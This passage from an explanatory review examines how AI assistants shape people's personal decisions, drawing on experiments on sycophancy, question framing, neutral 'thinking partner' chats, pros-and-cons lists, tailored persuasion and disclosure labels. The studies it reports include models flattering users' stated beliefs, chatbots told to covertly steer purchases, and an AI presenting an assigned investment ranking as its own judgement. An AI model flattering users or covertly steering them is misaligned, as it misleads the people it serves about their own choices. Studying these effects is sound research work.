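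The measure also favours Reflecti-Mate. The researchers used software that counts certain kinds of words and treated past-tense verbs as one sign of intuition. Someone who answers a question about past experiences will use the past tense, and someone who answers "What emotions come up when you think about making this decision?" will name emotions. The word counts may therefore mostly reflect which topics the assistant raised. If so, they still show that the assistant largely determined what people wrote about.

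Among Reflecti-Mate users, 72% agreed that its questions helped them integrate head, heart and gut, compared with 44% of those who used the simpler assistant. But ten people across the two groups complained that the assistant only asked questions or said they had expected advice, much as some clients of genetic counsellors had. The study didn't record participants' decisions, so it can't show whether a more analytical conversation makes people more likely to take a job or leave a partner.

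### Leading questions from the user

Kim and colleagues' tests showed that a user's wording can lead the model. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured how wording affects sycophancy. They started with 40 debatable yes/no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten other messages on the same point, including plain statements, beliefs ("I believe that…") and convictions ("I am convinced that…"), both for and against. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered all 440 messages ten times. Two AI judges scored every answer for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

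Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Answers to the other messages scored 24 percentage points of the scale higher, according to the paper, and were more sycophantic the more certain the user seemed. But most answers were only mildly sycophantic, with a median score of 1.

As a remedy, the researchers then tested turning the user's statement into a question before answering it. In the simpler version, a single model follows three steps.

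1. It takes the user's message, for example "I'm convinced that taking the job is the right choice."
2. It repeats the message as a question without pronouns: "Is taking the job the right choice?"
3. It answers that question.

In the other version, one model rewrites the message and passes only the question to a second model, which answers it. The table compares both versions with a plain instruction not to be sycophantic. The last column converts the paper's estimates into the odds that an answer scores above any given point on the scale. With the plain instruction, the estimate fell by 0.62, from 1.13 to 0.51. Since *e*^−0.62 is about 0.54, the odds were 46% lower.

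| Treatment of the user's statement | Estimate | Odds of a higher sycophancy score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered as it stood | 1.13 | – |
| Answered with an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 46% lower |
| Turned into a question and answered by the same model | 0.16 | 62% lower |
| Turned into a question by a separate model | −0.55 | 81% lower |

The separate model may work better because the model that answers never sees how sure the user was. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped much less, lowering the odds by about 21%.

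Telling a model not to be sycophantic can also bias it against the user. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on disputes in which the user was one of the parties. The instruction had little effect on a small Qwen model, which still strongly favoured the user, but it made GPT-4.1 favour the other party. For someone asking about a quarrel with their partner over a move, that would mean advice biased towards the partner instead of towards them.

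The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary for general readers, advises users to ask questions rather than state beliefs, and suggests that developers add the rewording step to the system prompt. Rewording a belief as a question takes users little effort, but it can discard information. If someone has thought about a job for months and is now convinced they want it, their conviction may be the best evidence of what they value. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that automatic rewording could subtly change what the user meant. They tested only single messages written by an AI model, so the effect on real conversations is unknown.

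Sycophancy reinforces whichever way each user leans, so it mainly causes spread influence. Rewording should reduce this by hiding the user's lean, but the model's answers may then reflect its own lean, which is the same for everyone. A developer who adopts rewording should therefore check whether users' decisions have started to shift in one direction.

Rewording also keeps the focus on the option the user first raised. "Is taking the job the right choice?" hides the user's opinion but still names only one option, and a model might answer "Is staying the right choice?" differently.

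### Three questions about the job offer

An assistant's questions can also be more or less open. Each question in the table could start a conversation about the job in another city.

| Question | Answer it suggests | Topic it selects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Wouldn't you regret giving up 15,000 a year?" | Yes, so take the job | Money and regret |
| "What excites you about the new job?" | None in particular, though it assumes that something does | The attractions of moving |
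| "What matters most to you in this decision?" | None | The user's priorities |

The first is plainly a leading question. The second seems open, because the user can name anything from the work to the weather, but every answer is a reason to move. If the user mentions a more senior role and the assistant asks what they would do with it, the conversation soon contains several reasons for moving and none for staying. Even an accurate summary in the user's own words would then be one-sided. Starting with "What would you miss about your life here?" would instead draw out reasons for staying.

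The third question is much better, because the user could mention the pay, their partner or something the assistant would never have guessed. But it still selects a topic. The word "most" limits the user to a single priority, which suits someone with one overriding concern better than someone with five moderate ones. "To you" may lead the user to set aside what their partner wants. The question also frames the decision as whether to accept the job offer, when the user's real problem might be boredom at work that a different job nearby would solve.

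The assistant could go further and ask, "What would you like to think through?" This lets the user choose even the topic, but gives little help to someone who came because they didn't know where to start. The assistant also has to choose what to follow up, however open the first question is. If the user answers "my partner, and my career", the next question will probably be about one or the other.

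### Letting the user choose the topic

An assistant can give the user back part of that choice. In *Why This and Not That?*, a follow-up to the Reflecti-Mate study, Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026) had the assistant pause whenever it was about to change the subject. It told the user what it had noticed, for example that they had written much more about feelings than about practical matters. It then asked why that might be and what they would like to explore next. It listed the topics in random order and didn't reveal which one it would have picked.

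The 62 participants, all facing major decisions of their own, reached 232 of these pauses. In 54.7% of them, the participants chose something other than the assistant's default. So if the assistant had changed the subject without asking, it would have gone against the user's choice in more than half of these cases. The most common explanation for an imbalance, given 27.6% of the time, was that the user had deliberately concentrated on what mattered to them. Others blamed guilt, habit or the need to pay bills, and some didn't know why. In 19 pauses that looked alike to the assistant, users gave eight different kinds of explanation.

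Telling people about an imbalance could push them to correct it. In 74.4% of the cases where users continued the conversation, they moved away from the topic they had covered most. The researchers see this as a sign that the assistant's observation encouraged users to broaden their thinking. But someone picking at random from three topics would move away from any one of them 67% of the time, so the effect may be small. The study had no comparison group that chose topics without hearing the observation. The assistant also decided when to pause and which three topics to offer, so users had limited choice.

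Open questions reduce the influence an assistant has by suggesting an answer, but it still influences users by choosing the topic. That influence is directional if the assistant asks everyone about the same thing first and the topic favours one option, as asking what excites people about a new job probably does. Randomising the first topic would still influence each user, but not all in the same direction. Letting users choose the topic seems the best way to reduce this influence, though it adds a step and they may never reach something important they hadn't considered.

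The Reflecti-Mate studies recorded what people wrote and chose to discuss, not what they did, so we don't yet know how much the topic affects what people decide. A study that randomly assigned people to begin with their feelings, the practicalities or their past experience would help to answer this.

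## An AI thinking partner told to recommend nothing

An assistant instructed never to recommend anything can discuss a decision at length, raising considerations and asking questions. Rahman and colleagues tested whether people's values still shift after such a conversation. People who talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini gave more weight to personal interests immediately afterwards than people who read a fixed text. The difference was similar for all three models and had almost disappeared by the next task.

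### Advising strangers on three dilemmas

The researchers recruited 200 US adults online and randomly divided them into four groups of 50. In each of three tasks, each participant read a real request for advice from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice to the poster, and answered questions about their own values.

In all three requests, the poster's own interests conflicted with their ties to other people. One poster had to choose between a better-paid, more senior job in another city and staying in a city that they and their partner liked. Another, aged 18, wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law to protect the family's reputation. The third paid half his family's rent and provided most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability, and had just signed a tenancy agreement for a home two hours away.

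The first and third tasks involved no AI. In the second, three of the groups talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. They could move on after sending five messages or after ten minutes. The system prompt instructed the model to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend an action, argue for any value or settle the dilemma. The prompt named no values. Every conversation began with the same question about what was worth weighing, so that the model had no opinion from the user to agree with. After that, participants typed whatever they liked.

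The fourth group, the control, read a text of about 350 words on the same screen and couldn't reply to it. The researchers produced this text by having the three models restate the considerations in each dilemma, then having an LLM merge the results.

The experiment also used counterbalancing. The values questionnaire came in three parts, one for each task, and some parts tended to produce higher scores. For two of the four kinds of value, the gap was as large as 0.37 points, close to the size of the effect the researchers found. But every group saw the same mix of parts and dilemmas in each task, so these gaps don't favour one group over another.

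### The personal-versus-social score

The questionnaire is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle so that neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite ones tend to conflict. Respondents read short descriptions of what matters to various people and rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them. Each task used 19 descriptions, 17 of which counted towards the main score.

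| Group of values | What it covers | Side | Ratings per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness to change | Independence, new experiences, pleasure | Personal | 4 |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth | Personal | 3 |
| Conservation | Security, tradition, following rules | Social | 5 |
| Self-transcendence | Care for others, fairness, nature | Social | 5 |

The other two descriptions concern humility and saving face, which fall between these groups. If *O*, *E*, *C* and *T* are a person's average ratings for the four groups in the order of the table, their score is

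(4*O* + 3*E*)/7 − (5*C* + 5*T*)/10.

The score is the average of the seven personal ratings minus the average of the ten social ones. A positive score means the person gives personal values more weight. Rating everything a point higher doesn't change the score, because both averages rise by the same amount.

Suppose a participant's averages are 4 for openness to change, 3 for self-enhancement, 3.5 for conservation and 4.5 for self-transcendence. The personal average is 25/7, or 3.57, and the social average is 4, so the score is −0.43. If the participant then raises each of the three self-enhancement ratings by one point and changes nothing else, the score rises to zero.

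The researchers needed to separate the effect of the conversations from anything else that changed between tasks, such as growing familiarity with the questionnaire. They therefore calculated a contrast for each model:

contrast = (change in the AI group's average score) − (change in the control group's average score).

If the AI group rises from −0.4 to 0.1 while the control group rises from −0.4 to −0.3, the contrast is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

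### A shift that faded by the next task

All four groups started with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47, which means they gave social values more weight. In the second task, the groups that talked with a model gave personal values more weight. The contrast was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini (*d* = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). The ChatGPT contrast is the same size as the rise in the example, where someone rates three descriptions one point higher.

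The paper's figures imply a margin of error of about 0.26 points on each contrast, so the true effect of any one model could be quite small or well over half a point. The three contrasts aren't independent confirmations of one another, because they share a control group. If the 50 people in that group happened to score low in the second task, all three shifts would look too large.

Most of the change was in self-enhancement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group. Self-transcendence ratings hardly changed, so the conversations made achievement and power seem more important by comparison but don't seem to have made people care much less about others. Whether that is harmful depends on the person. Giving their own plans more weight might help someone who habitually gives them up for a partner, but it might not help someone who already puts work first.

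By the third task, the differences between the AI groups and the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points. The AI groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points after the second task, but about a third of the narrowing came from a 0.11-point rise in the control group's score. The margins of error were wide enough that the experiment could easily have missed a lingering shift of 0.2 points.

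The influence may have faded because it wears off within minutes, which would be good news for users, or because participants had moved on to a different person's problem and were no longer thinking about the earlier conversation. A user who sleeps on a job offer returns to the same decision the next morning, possibly with the chat still open. To find out whether waiting helps, researchers would need to measure people's values again while they are still considering the same dilemma.

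Timing also matters when an assistant tries to learn what its users value. Rahman and colleagues point out that a profile of someone's values taken straight after a conversation may partly reflect the conversation. If an assistant discusses the job offer for ten minutes, then asks about the user's priorities and tailors its help to the answers, it could be responding to a lean it had just created. Asking about priorities before the discussion would avoid this.

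### Moving together without becoming alike

The average shift of 0.43 points doesn't show how many people moved. Everyone might have risen by that amount, or a fifth of them might have risen by about two points while the rest didn't change. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone rises by 0.43 points from an average of −0.4, the share whose questionnaire answers rate personal values above social ones would grow from about 32% to 51%.

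A shared shift like this can leave people as different as they were. Suppose three participants score −1.2, −0.4 and 0.4, and each rises by 0.4. Their new scores are −0.8, 0 and 0.8. The average has moved, but the gaps between the participants are the same, and they still disagree about what matters most.

The researchers tested for convergence by measuring how far each person's ratings for the four groups of values lay from the average of everyone else in their group. They found no sign that people were converging on the same ranking of values. By the third task, though, people in the AI groups varied less than the control group in how sharply they separated the values they rated highly from the rest, a difference equal to 39% of the original variation. This difference appeared only after the shift in the average had faded, and the researchers offer no firm explanation for it. An experiment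 of this size is better at detecting a change in an average than a change in variation, so the researchers may have missed a slight convergence.

Participants' advice didn't become detectably more similar either. They did pick up language from their own conversations. The share of words in their advice that also appeared in the model's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for their own conversation than for someone else's with the same model about the same dilemma. The longest run of shared words averaged fewer than two, leaving out common words such as "the", so they weren't copying. Each person picked up something different, so the advice stayed varied.

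The models' replies were much more alike than the participants' messages. On a scale where 1 means that two texts have the same meaning, the replies that different participants got from a model on the same dilemma had a similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, compared with only 0.49 to 0.56 for the participants' own messages. So people with different thoughts about a dilemma got much the same considerations back, which could explain why they moved in the same direction.

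Developers therefore can't take varied outcomes as proof that an assistant is neutral. Its users might make very different choices about jobs and relationships, for different reasons, while all giving slightly more weight to their careers than they otherwise would. Developers could detect that shift only by comparing users with people who didn't have the conversation.

User ratings wouldn't reveal this influence. Participants rated their model on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and trust, and all three models scored above the midpoint on every one. Together, the ratings explained 7.5% of the variation in how far people's scores moved, which could easily be chance. The control group liked its fixed text almost as much, which also makes it hard to say how useful the conversations were. No group talked with a model that was free to make recommendations, so the experiment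 can't show what participants lost through the ban.

### What might have caused the shift

The contrasts compare a conversation with an AI text, so they don't measure the effect of using AI versus not using it. The text may also have influenced the control group. The full effect of the conversations is larger than the contrasts suggest if the text pushed people towards personal values, and smaller if it pushed them the other way. Adding a group that read the dilemma and wrote its advice without any AI input would settle this.

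The AI groups also spent longer on the second task, 12.4 to 13.7 minutes compared with 9.1 minutes for the control group, and had to put their thoughts into at least a few messages. The extra time spent thinking about a stranger's career might be enough to bring ambition to mind, whoever or whatever asks the questions. There is some evidence that the exchange itself matters. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which a writing assistant moved people's attitudes more than the same suggestions did as static text, but that assistant was biased toward one side. To isolate the effect of the exchange, researchers could have another group write private notes about the dilemma for as long as the others spend chatting.

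Writing the advice could also have contributed, because people often adjust their views to fit what they have just written. Someone who tells a stranger to take the better job may then rate achievement as more important to themselves. If the conversations led more people in the AI groups to give that advice, those groups would show a larger shift. The researchers didn't record which option each participant recommended, but two people could read the 600 pieces of advice and mark whether each favours the personal or the social option. With 150 people in the AI groups and 50 in the control group, this would be likely to detect only a difference of at least about 23 percentage points.

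So the experiment didn't measure any decisions participants made, either for themselves or for the strangers they advised. Rahman and colleagues argue that a temporary shift still matters, because earlier research found that the values on someone's mind during a decision best predict it. This makes an effect on decisions plausible, but a shift of less than half a point on a questionnaire may be too small to change many decisions.

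It's also unclear how the result would apply to people's own decisions. Someone with a real job offer knows their partner, their finances and their history, and may be harder to influence than someone who has read a few hundred words about a stranger. They may also talk to the assistant for longer, tell it more and come back to it several times, which Rahman and colleagues think could make the effect larger or more persistent.

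They attribute the direction of the shift to the models passing on their own values. Many studies have found that the output of commercial models reflects the priorities of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which value independence and achievement more than most other societies do. The three models moved people in almost the same direction around Schwartz's circle, as this explanation would predict.

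That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three models had the same prompt, opening message and dilemmas, and any of these could have set the direction. For example, a thinking partner might naturally ask what the poster wants, which draws attention to the poster's own interests. The researchers compared the length and similarity of the models' replies but didn't measure which values those replies emphasised. They could test their explanation by repeating the experiment with human thinking partners, or with a model that has different values. If people shifted just as far after talking to another person, the cause would more likely be the discussion than the models' training.

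### Neutral assistants in other experiments

Other researchers have used neutral assistants as a comparison for chatbots that try to persuade people. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that secretly steered people towards bad purchases and unhealthy ways of handling emotional problems. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that argued an action was more or less wrong than the participant thought. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that tried to change opinions on US defence spending.

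| Subject | What the neutral assistant did | What happened to the people who used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases | Helped them choose the most suitable of four options | The choice improved in 32% of cases and got worse in 28% |
| Emotional problems | Did the same for ways of coping | The choice improved in 28% of cases and got worse in 13% |
| Moral judgements | Chatted about unrelated topics, such as cats and dogs | The average rating hardly changed (5.58 before, 5.55 straight after, on a nine-point scale) |
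| Defence spending | Discussed the subject with balanced questions | Average support fell by 0.25 points on an eight-point scale |

In Teng and colleagues' experiment, a "neutral" chat was five minutes of small talk unrelated to the moral questions, such as whether it's wrong for a manager to promote a relative who does her job badly. Participants' average rating was 5.58 before the chat, 5.55 straight afterwards and 5.38 two weeks later, when 47 of the 53 answered again. These differences could be due to chance. The results suggest that the average changes little when people answer the questions again, but they don't show that a balanced discussion of the manager's behaviour would have left it unchanged.

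Even in the small-talk group, a steady average could hide movement in both directions. Extreme ratings often drift towards the middle when people answer a second time, and because this group mixed high and low ratings, that drift would have cancelled out in the average. The persuasive chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, which raised low ratings and lowered high ones. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out drift as an explanation for the persuasive chatbot's effect.

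The neutral assistant in Sabour and colleagues' experiment was told to benefit the user, and the researchers had designed one option to be best, so it wasn't neutral between the options. Those instructions are reasonable for helping someone choose a fitness tracker within a budget, but nobody can design a best answer into a choice between a job and a partner. In the purchases, about 60% of choices changed after the conversation, almost as many for the worse as for the better, though the paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 36%, for those that got worse. This looks like influence spread in both directions. But no group rated the options twice without talking to an assistant, so some people may have changed their minds on their own. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the model, GPT-4o, may also have contributed.

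The assistant that discussed defence spending is closest to Rahman and colleagues' thinking partner. Its prompt told it to remain neutral, ask balanced questions and avoid persuading the user. Rahman and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that a model told to stay neutral can still change people's preferences, but it supports the claim only weakly. After correcting for the number of tests they ran, Wise and colleagues found a reliable change only among people who talked to the chatbot that argued for spending cuts.

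The paper's figures for the neutral chatbot are also hard to reconcile. Of the 122 people who used it, 24 ended up favouring more spending than before, 17 favoured less and 81 didn't change. For average support to fall by 0.25 points, support among those 17 would have to have fallen by more than three points on average, but the paper describes drops of one or two points for this chatbot.

Rahman and colleagues may have found a clearer shift for several reasons. Their participants rated different descriptions each time, so they couldn't repeat their earlier answers to stay consistent. In the other three experiments, people answered the same questions before and after the conversation, often within minutes. Rahman and colleagues also chose dilemmas that all involved the same conflict between personal and social values and measured that conflict directly, which makes a common lean easier to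 detect. And people may have firmer opinions about defence spending than about how closely a stranger's description resembles them.

The other experiments weren't set up to detect influence from the neutral chatbot, because they used it as the baseline for judging the persuasive ones. If the neutral chatbot also changes people's views, it distorts the results. The chatbot that argued for cuts in defence spending lowered support for spending by 0.44 points compared with people's earlier answers, but by only 0.19 points compared with the neutral chatbot, which could be due to chance. The chatbot that argued for more spending raised support by 0.18 points compared with people's earlier answers, but by 0.43 points compared with the neutral chatbot. Without a group that talked to no chatbot, we can't tell which comparison is more accurate.

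## Making reasons explicit through pros and cons, explanations and disclosure

"Making reasons explicit" can mean three things in a conversation about a personal decision. The user can list their own reasons for and against each option, the assistant can explain why it favours one of them, or the assistant can disclose that its reply may influence the user. These may have different effects, because the user's list comes from their own memory and values, the explanation contains arguments the assistant chose, and the disclosure contains no argument.

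### Weighing pros and cons equally

In 1772 Benjamin Franklin wrote to Joseph Priestley, who had asked for advice on a difficult decision. Franklin described his own method for making decisions but didn't say what to choose. He divided a sheet of paper into two columns, Pro and Con, and filled them in over three or four days. He then struck out reasons that balanced each other, such as one pro against two cons that together mattered about as much, and decided by what was left. A user with the job offer might judge that the extra pay matters about as much as nearby friends and the cost of moving combined. Striking out all three could leave career prospects in one column and the partner's wish in the other, so the user would at least know what they have to compare.

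Counsellors use a structured form of listing pros and cons called decisional balance, in which they explore the advantages and disadvantages of changing and of staying the same, giving each equal attention. Motivational interviewing, first used with problem drinkers, is deliberately one-sided. The counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for changing, and responds respectfully to reasons against it without asking for more.

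Miller and Rose (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing and Decisional Balance*, reviewed the studies that had measured what people did after a decisional balance, an exercise in weighing pros and cons, and concluded that it tends to lower commitment to change in people who are still undecided. In a trial by Carey and colleagues (2006) with 509 heavy-drinking college students, motivational interviewing reduced drinking, but the benefit disappeared when counsellors added a decisional balance. The researchers noted that the exercise had reminded students of what they gained from drinking. In four experiments on people's own goals, Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012) found that considering a goal's good and bad consequences made people less committed to it if they hadn't yet decided to pursue it, and more committed if they had.

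Not every study found a drop. Collins and Carey (2005) assigned 131 students who drank riskily to a decisional balance exercise in person, a written version or neither, and found no effect on drinking after two weeks or six months. Miller devised motivational interviewing, so he has a stake in the comparison.

Less commitment to change is a bad result for a heavy drinker, but it may be a good one for someone with a job offer who had thought only about the salary until listing the pros and cons reminded them of their friends. Miller and Rose recommend decisional balance when a counsellor wants to stay neutral, for example with people deciding whether to have children.

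But a procedure that treats both sides equally can still push people in one direction. If listing pros and cons makes undecided users less committed to moving, the exercise favours staying, because people who don't commit to moving stay where they are. Among users who have already decided, it would strengthen whichever choice they had made, which is spread influence. Giving everyone the same two blank columns could therefore produce both effects, and a test would need to ask users beforehand how decided they were to separate them.

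### The order in which reasons come to mind

Query theory, which Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007) set out in *Aspects of Endowment*, explains why the order of the two columns could also matter.

1. Someone who has to value an option puts separate questions to their own memory, such as "Why would I want this?" and "Why wouldn't I?"
2. They answer one question before the other, and their situation affects which comes first.
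3. Recalling answers to the first question makes answers to the second harder to recall.
4. The first side therefore supplies more reasons, and the valuation leans towards it.

Johnson and colleagues tested the theory on the endowment effect, the finding that people who own something, such as a coffee mug, typically ask at least twice as much for it as other people think it is worth. Owners and non-owners recalled different things about the mug, and what they recalled predicted the value they gave it. Changing the order of the questions removed the gap between their valuations, and could also create a similar gap between people who didn't own a mug.

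Suppose a user could think of five reasons to move and five to stay, but lists only three for whichever option the assistant asks about second. If the assistant asks about moving first, the user lists five reasons to move and three to stay. The numbers reverse if it asks about staying first, although the user's memories and values are the same. People usually list pros before cons, so an assistant that always asked for the "pros and cons" of moving would push every user slightly toward moving.

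Randomising which side comes first would spread this influence between the two sides without removing it. Asking for reasons for and against alternately might reduce it, since neither side would get a long head start. Writing the list over three or four days, as Franklin did, may reduce it more. He noticed that people rarely have the reasons for and against in mind at the same time, and someone who returns to the list later has another chance to fill the neglected column.

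The theory is about reasons people retrieve from memory, so it doesn't directly predict what happens when someone else supplies the facts, as an assistant does when it writes the list itself. It may also matter less for a job offer the user has discussed for weeks than for a mug someone received a few minutes ago.

### Reasons that are easy to put into words

People leave some reasons off a list of pros and cons because they are hard to put into words. In *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson and colleagues (1993) had students evaluate several posters, some humorous and some reproductions of paintings, and choose one to take home. Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster were more likely than those who did not to pick a humorous one, and they were less satisfied with their choice three weeks later.

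Wilson and colleagues think that people who analyse their reasons focus on features that are easy to describe and sound plausible, even if those features had little to do with why they first liked something. For example, it is easier to say why a joke is funny than why a painting is appealing. People then choose based on these reasons, but their first feelings return later.

This would be directional influence, because it moves people towards whatever is easiest to state. In the job example, 15,000 a year is easier to write down than feeling at home in a city. A written list might therefore favour the job even if the assistant contributed nothing to it.

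One experiment with posters is weak evidence for telling people not to list their reasons before moving house. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) tested a related claim, that people make better complex choices after a distraction than after careful thought, with 399 people and found no support for it. Their study didn't repeat the poster experiment, so it doesn't refute that result, but it is a reason for caution about any general warning against deliberate thought. A user could guard against the problem with little effort by noting which option they feel drawn to before starting the list, then asking what the list has left out if it favors a different option.

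### The same recommendation with personal arguments

When the assistant supplies the reasons, it can choose ones that suit the user. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested how much difference this makes when the recommendation and the evidence stay the same. They asked 240 Americans with stock market experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The companies were real but unnamed, and a card for each gave market data, a case for investing and a case against. Participants' first rankings covered all six possible orders.

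Before each conversation, the researchers assigned the AI a ranking to argue for, rotating through the six orders regardless of what the participant thought. The AI presented this ranking as its own judgement. For half the participants, it tied every argument to their job, age, income, household, home or values. For the other half, it used the same facts in the same sequence but left out the personal references. The researchers also matched the AI's manner of speaking to the personality of half the participants, but this had no reliable effect on their decisions.

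In the table, the change in ranking is the total number of places the companies moved, so swapping two neighbours counts as 2 and reversing the whole order counts as 4.

| Measure | General arguments | Personal arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average change in ranking | 1.02 | 1.72 |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Shift towards the AI's ranking in stated likelihood of investing (−200 to 200) | 27.4 | 27.6 |
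| Thought the AI's ranking was right (out of 7) | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Felt that the AI had influenced them (out of 7) | 4.5 | 5.2 |

Personal arguments led about 24 more people in every 100 to change their ranking. Roughly 0.5 of the extra 0.7 points of change brought people closer to the AI's ranking. But the arguments did not make people more likely to say they would invest in the AI's first choice rather than its last. A slight change of preference can reverse the order of nearly equal options, so the ranking may exaggerate how much people's views changed.

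Participants didn't invest any money in these companies. They also all talked to an AI that was arguing for a conclusion, so it's unclear how many of the 35.0% would have changed their ranking after just looking at the cards again. The result applies to an assistant that pursues a conclusion through the whole conversation, which few people would want from an adviser on a job or a relationship.

Rahman and colleagues found no detectable effect on seven ratings of the AI, including its intelligence, its trustworthiness and the quality of its replies, though they couldn't rule out a modest drop in likeability. User ratings therefore didn't reflect this influence, as was also the case with the thinking partner. However, participants who heard personal arguments were much more likely to say that the advice seemed tailored to them, and they felt more influenced, but they still changed their rankings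 more often.

People who began further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it, though they also thought it less likely to be right. The larger movement is partly arithmetic, because someone who already agrees with the AI can't move any closer. As a share of the distance available, people who started far away moved no more than the others. Self-described beginners and intermediate investors changed their rankings more often than advanced ones (52.0% against 38.6%), but this difference could be due to chance given the number of comparisons.

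Because the recommendations rotated, the experiment spread its influence across companies by design, and no company gained on average. The same persuasion would become directional if a broker's assistant always recommended the same company. It would also be difficult to spot, because each customer would get different reasons, and someone reading a sample of the conversations would see advice that seemed to take each person's life into account.

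Tailoring an argument to a person can help them. A human adviser should mention that a slow-growing investment suits a 30-year-old better than someone about to retire. In this experiment, though, the researchers had fixed the recommendation without considering the participant's circumstances, and the AI found personal reasons for whichever ranking it had to defend. An assistant could do the same with the job offer, telling a user in one conversation that someone with a partner needs the higher salary, and in another that someone with a partner should protect the home they share. A fact about the user's life that fits both conclusions equally well isn't a reason to choose either.

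### Advisers that share the user's reasons

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with the user's values. The study used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the US and the UK, then showed each person eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers and asked which adviser they would want to consult. In the paper's illustrative example, a parent who cares most about the people close to them has to choose between a promotion and time with their children.

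| Recommendation | Reason | How often people chose this kind of adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the family time | Being present is how you care for your children | 31% |
| Keep the family time | Refusing now leaves you free for a bigger offer later | 29% |
| Take the promotion | The extra money is how you will care for them in the long run | 40% |

The most popular adviser argued from the participant's leading value but recommended the option that this value seemed to count against. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative in terms they accept. That would be encouraging, because people who seek out the other side are less likely to be swayed by an assistant that agrees with them.

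The percentages give weaker support for this than they appear to. Two of the three advisers made the same recommendation, so participants who wanted to hear it had to divide their choices between them. Together, those two advisers got 60%. Two of the three also argued from the participant's leading value, and they got 71%, compared with the 67% expected if participants had picked at random. The researchers inferred what participants would do in the dilemmas from the questionnaire rather than asking them, and a parent who puts family first might still want the promotion. Some of the 40% who chose the third adviser may have picked the one who agreed with them.

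The preference also faded when participants chose an adviser for new tasks without first seeing its replies. No adviser was reliably preferred over the others, and participants declined to use any of them in 12% of cases when they would consult the adviser and 38% when it would act for them.

Park and colleagues measured whom people would ask for advice, but not whether the advice influenced them. The replies in their study do show that an assistant "sharing" someone's values proves little, because care for one's children can justify either choice. Park and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, which would mean that a sycophantic assistant gets the least scrutiny.

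### Labels, warnings and noticing

Disclosure leaves the reasons unchanged but can tell the user that an AI wrote the text, that the text is tailored to them, or that it favours one side. Rahman and colleagues compare experiments on all three. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, even to people who believed the label. Matz and colleagues told readers that a language model had written a message and matched it to their personality, and the message still persuaded them. In the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, people who read a warning that their AI writing assistant was biased still moved towards the side it favoured.

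The first result isn't necessarily a failure, because a reader who ignores the label may be judging the policy argument on its merits, which don't depend on who wrote it. A warning about bias, however, gives the reader a reason to discount the text. Discounting may be particularly hard with a writing assistant, since the opinion ends up in a text that people regard as their own.

The banner in Epstein and colleagues' search experiment reduced the shift, perhaps because it showed people which way to correct. "This reply was written by AI" gives a user with a job offer elsewhere nothing to correct for. "This reply may be biased" is little better, because the user doesn't know whether to give more weight to moving or to staying. A useful disclosure would give the direction and size of the effect, which the developer would first have to measure in an experiment. For example, it might state that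 in tests, 4 more users in every 100 accepted a job elsewhere after talking to the assistant than without it.

People can also notice an influence without any disclosure. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had people discuss two products with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4, an older model, and then make a hypothetical purchase. The researchers told the assistant to steer people subtly towards one product without lying, and varied which one. The direction of the steering determined the choice of about 36% of participants. Afterwards, 61% said they had noticed an attempt to influence them. The steering still affected this group, though less than it affected those who hadn't noticed.

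Werner and colleagues didn't decide at random who noticed, so this doesn't show that awareness protects people only a little. Those who did notice may have been more sceptical from the start, or may have become suspicious only when asked in the survey. To measure how much noticing protects people, researchers would have to warn a random half of the participants before the conversation.

Reminding users that the choice is theirs is weaker still. In the investment experiment, the AI regularly told participants that the decision was theirs and was instructed not to ask them to change their rankings, but they still changed them. Ending every reply with "but it's your decision" is truthful, but it probably doesn't reduce an assistant's influence much.

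### Whether users check the reasons

The main defence of explicit reasons is that users can check and reject them. If an assistant mentions that rents in the new city are twice as high, the user can look them up. Advice without reasons gives the user nothing to check, yet in the experiments by Krügel and colleagues it swayed people at least as much as advice with an argument. On this view, a reason may leave people freer even if it persuades more of them, because they could have checked it and rejected it.

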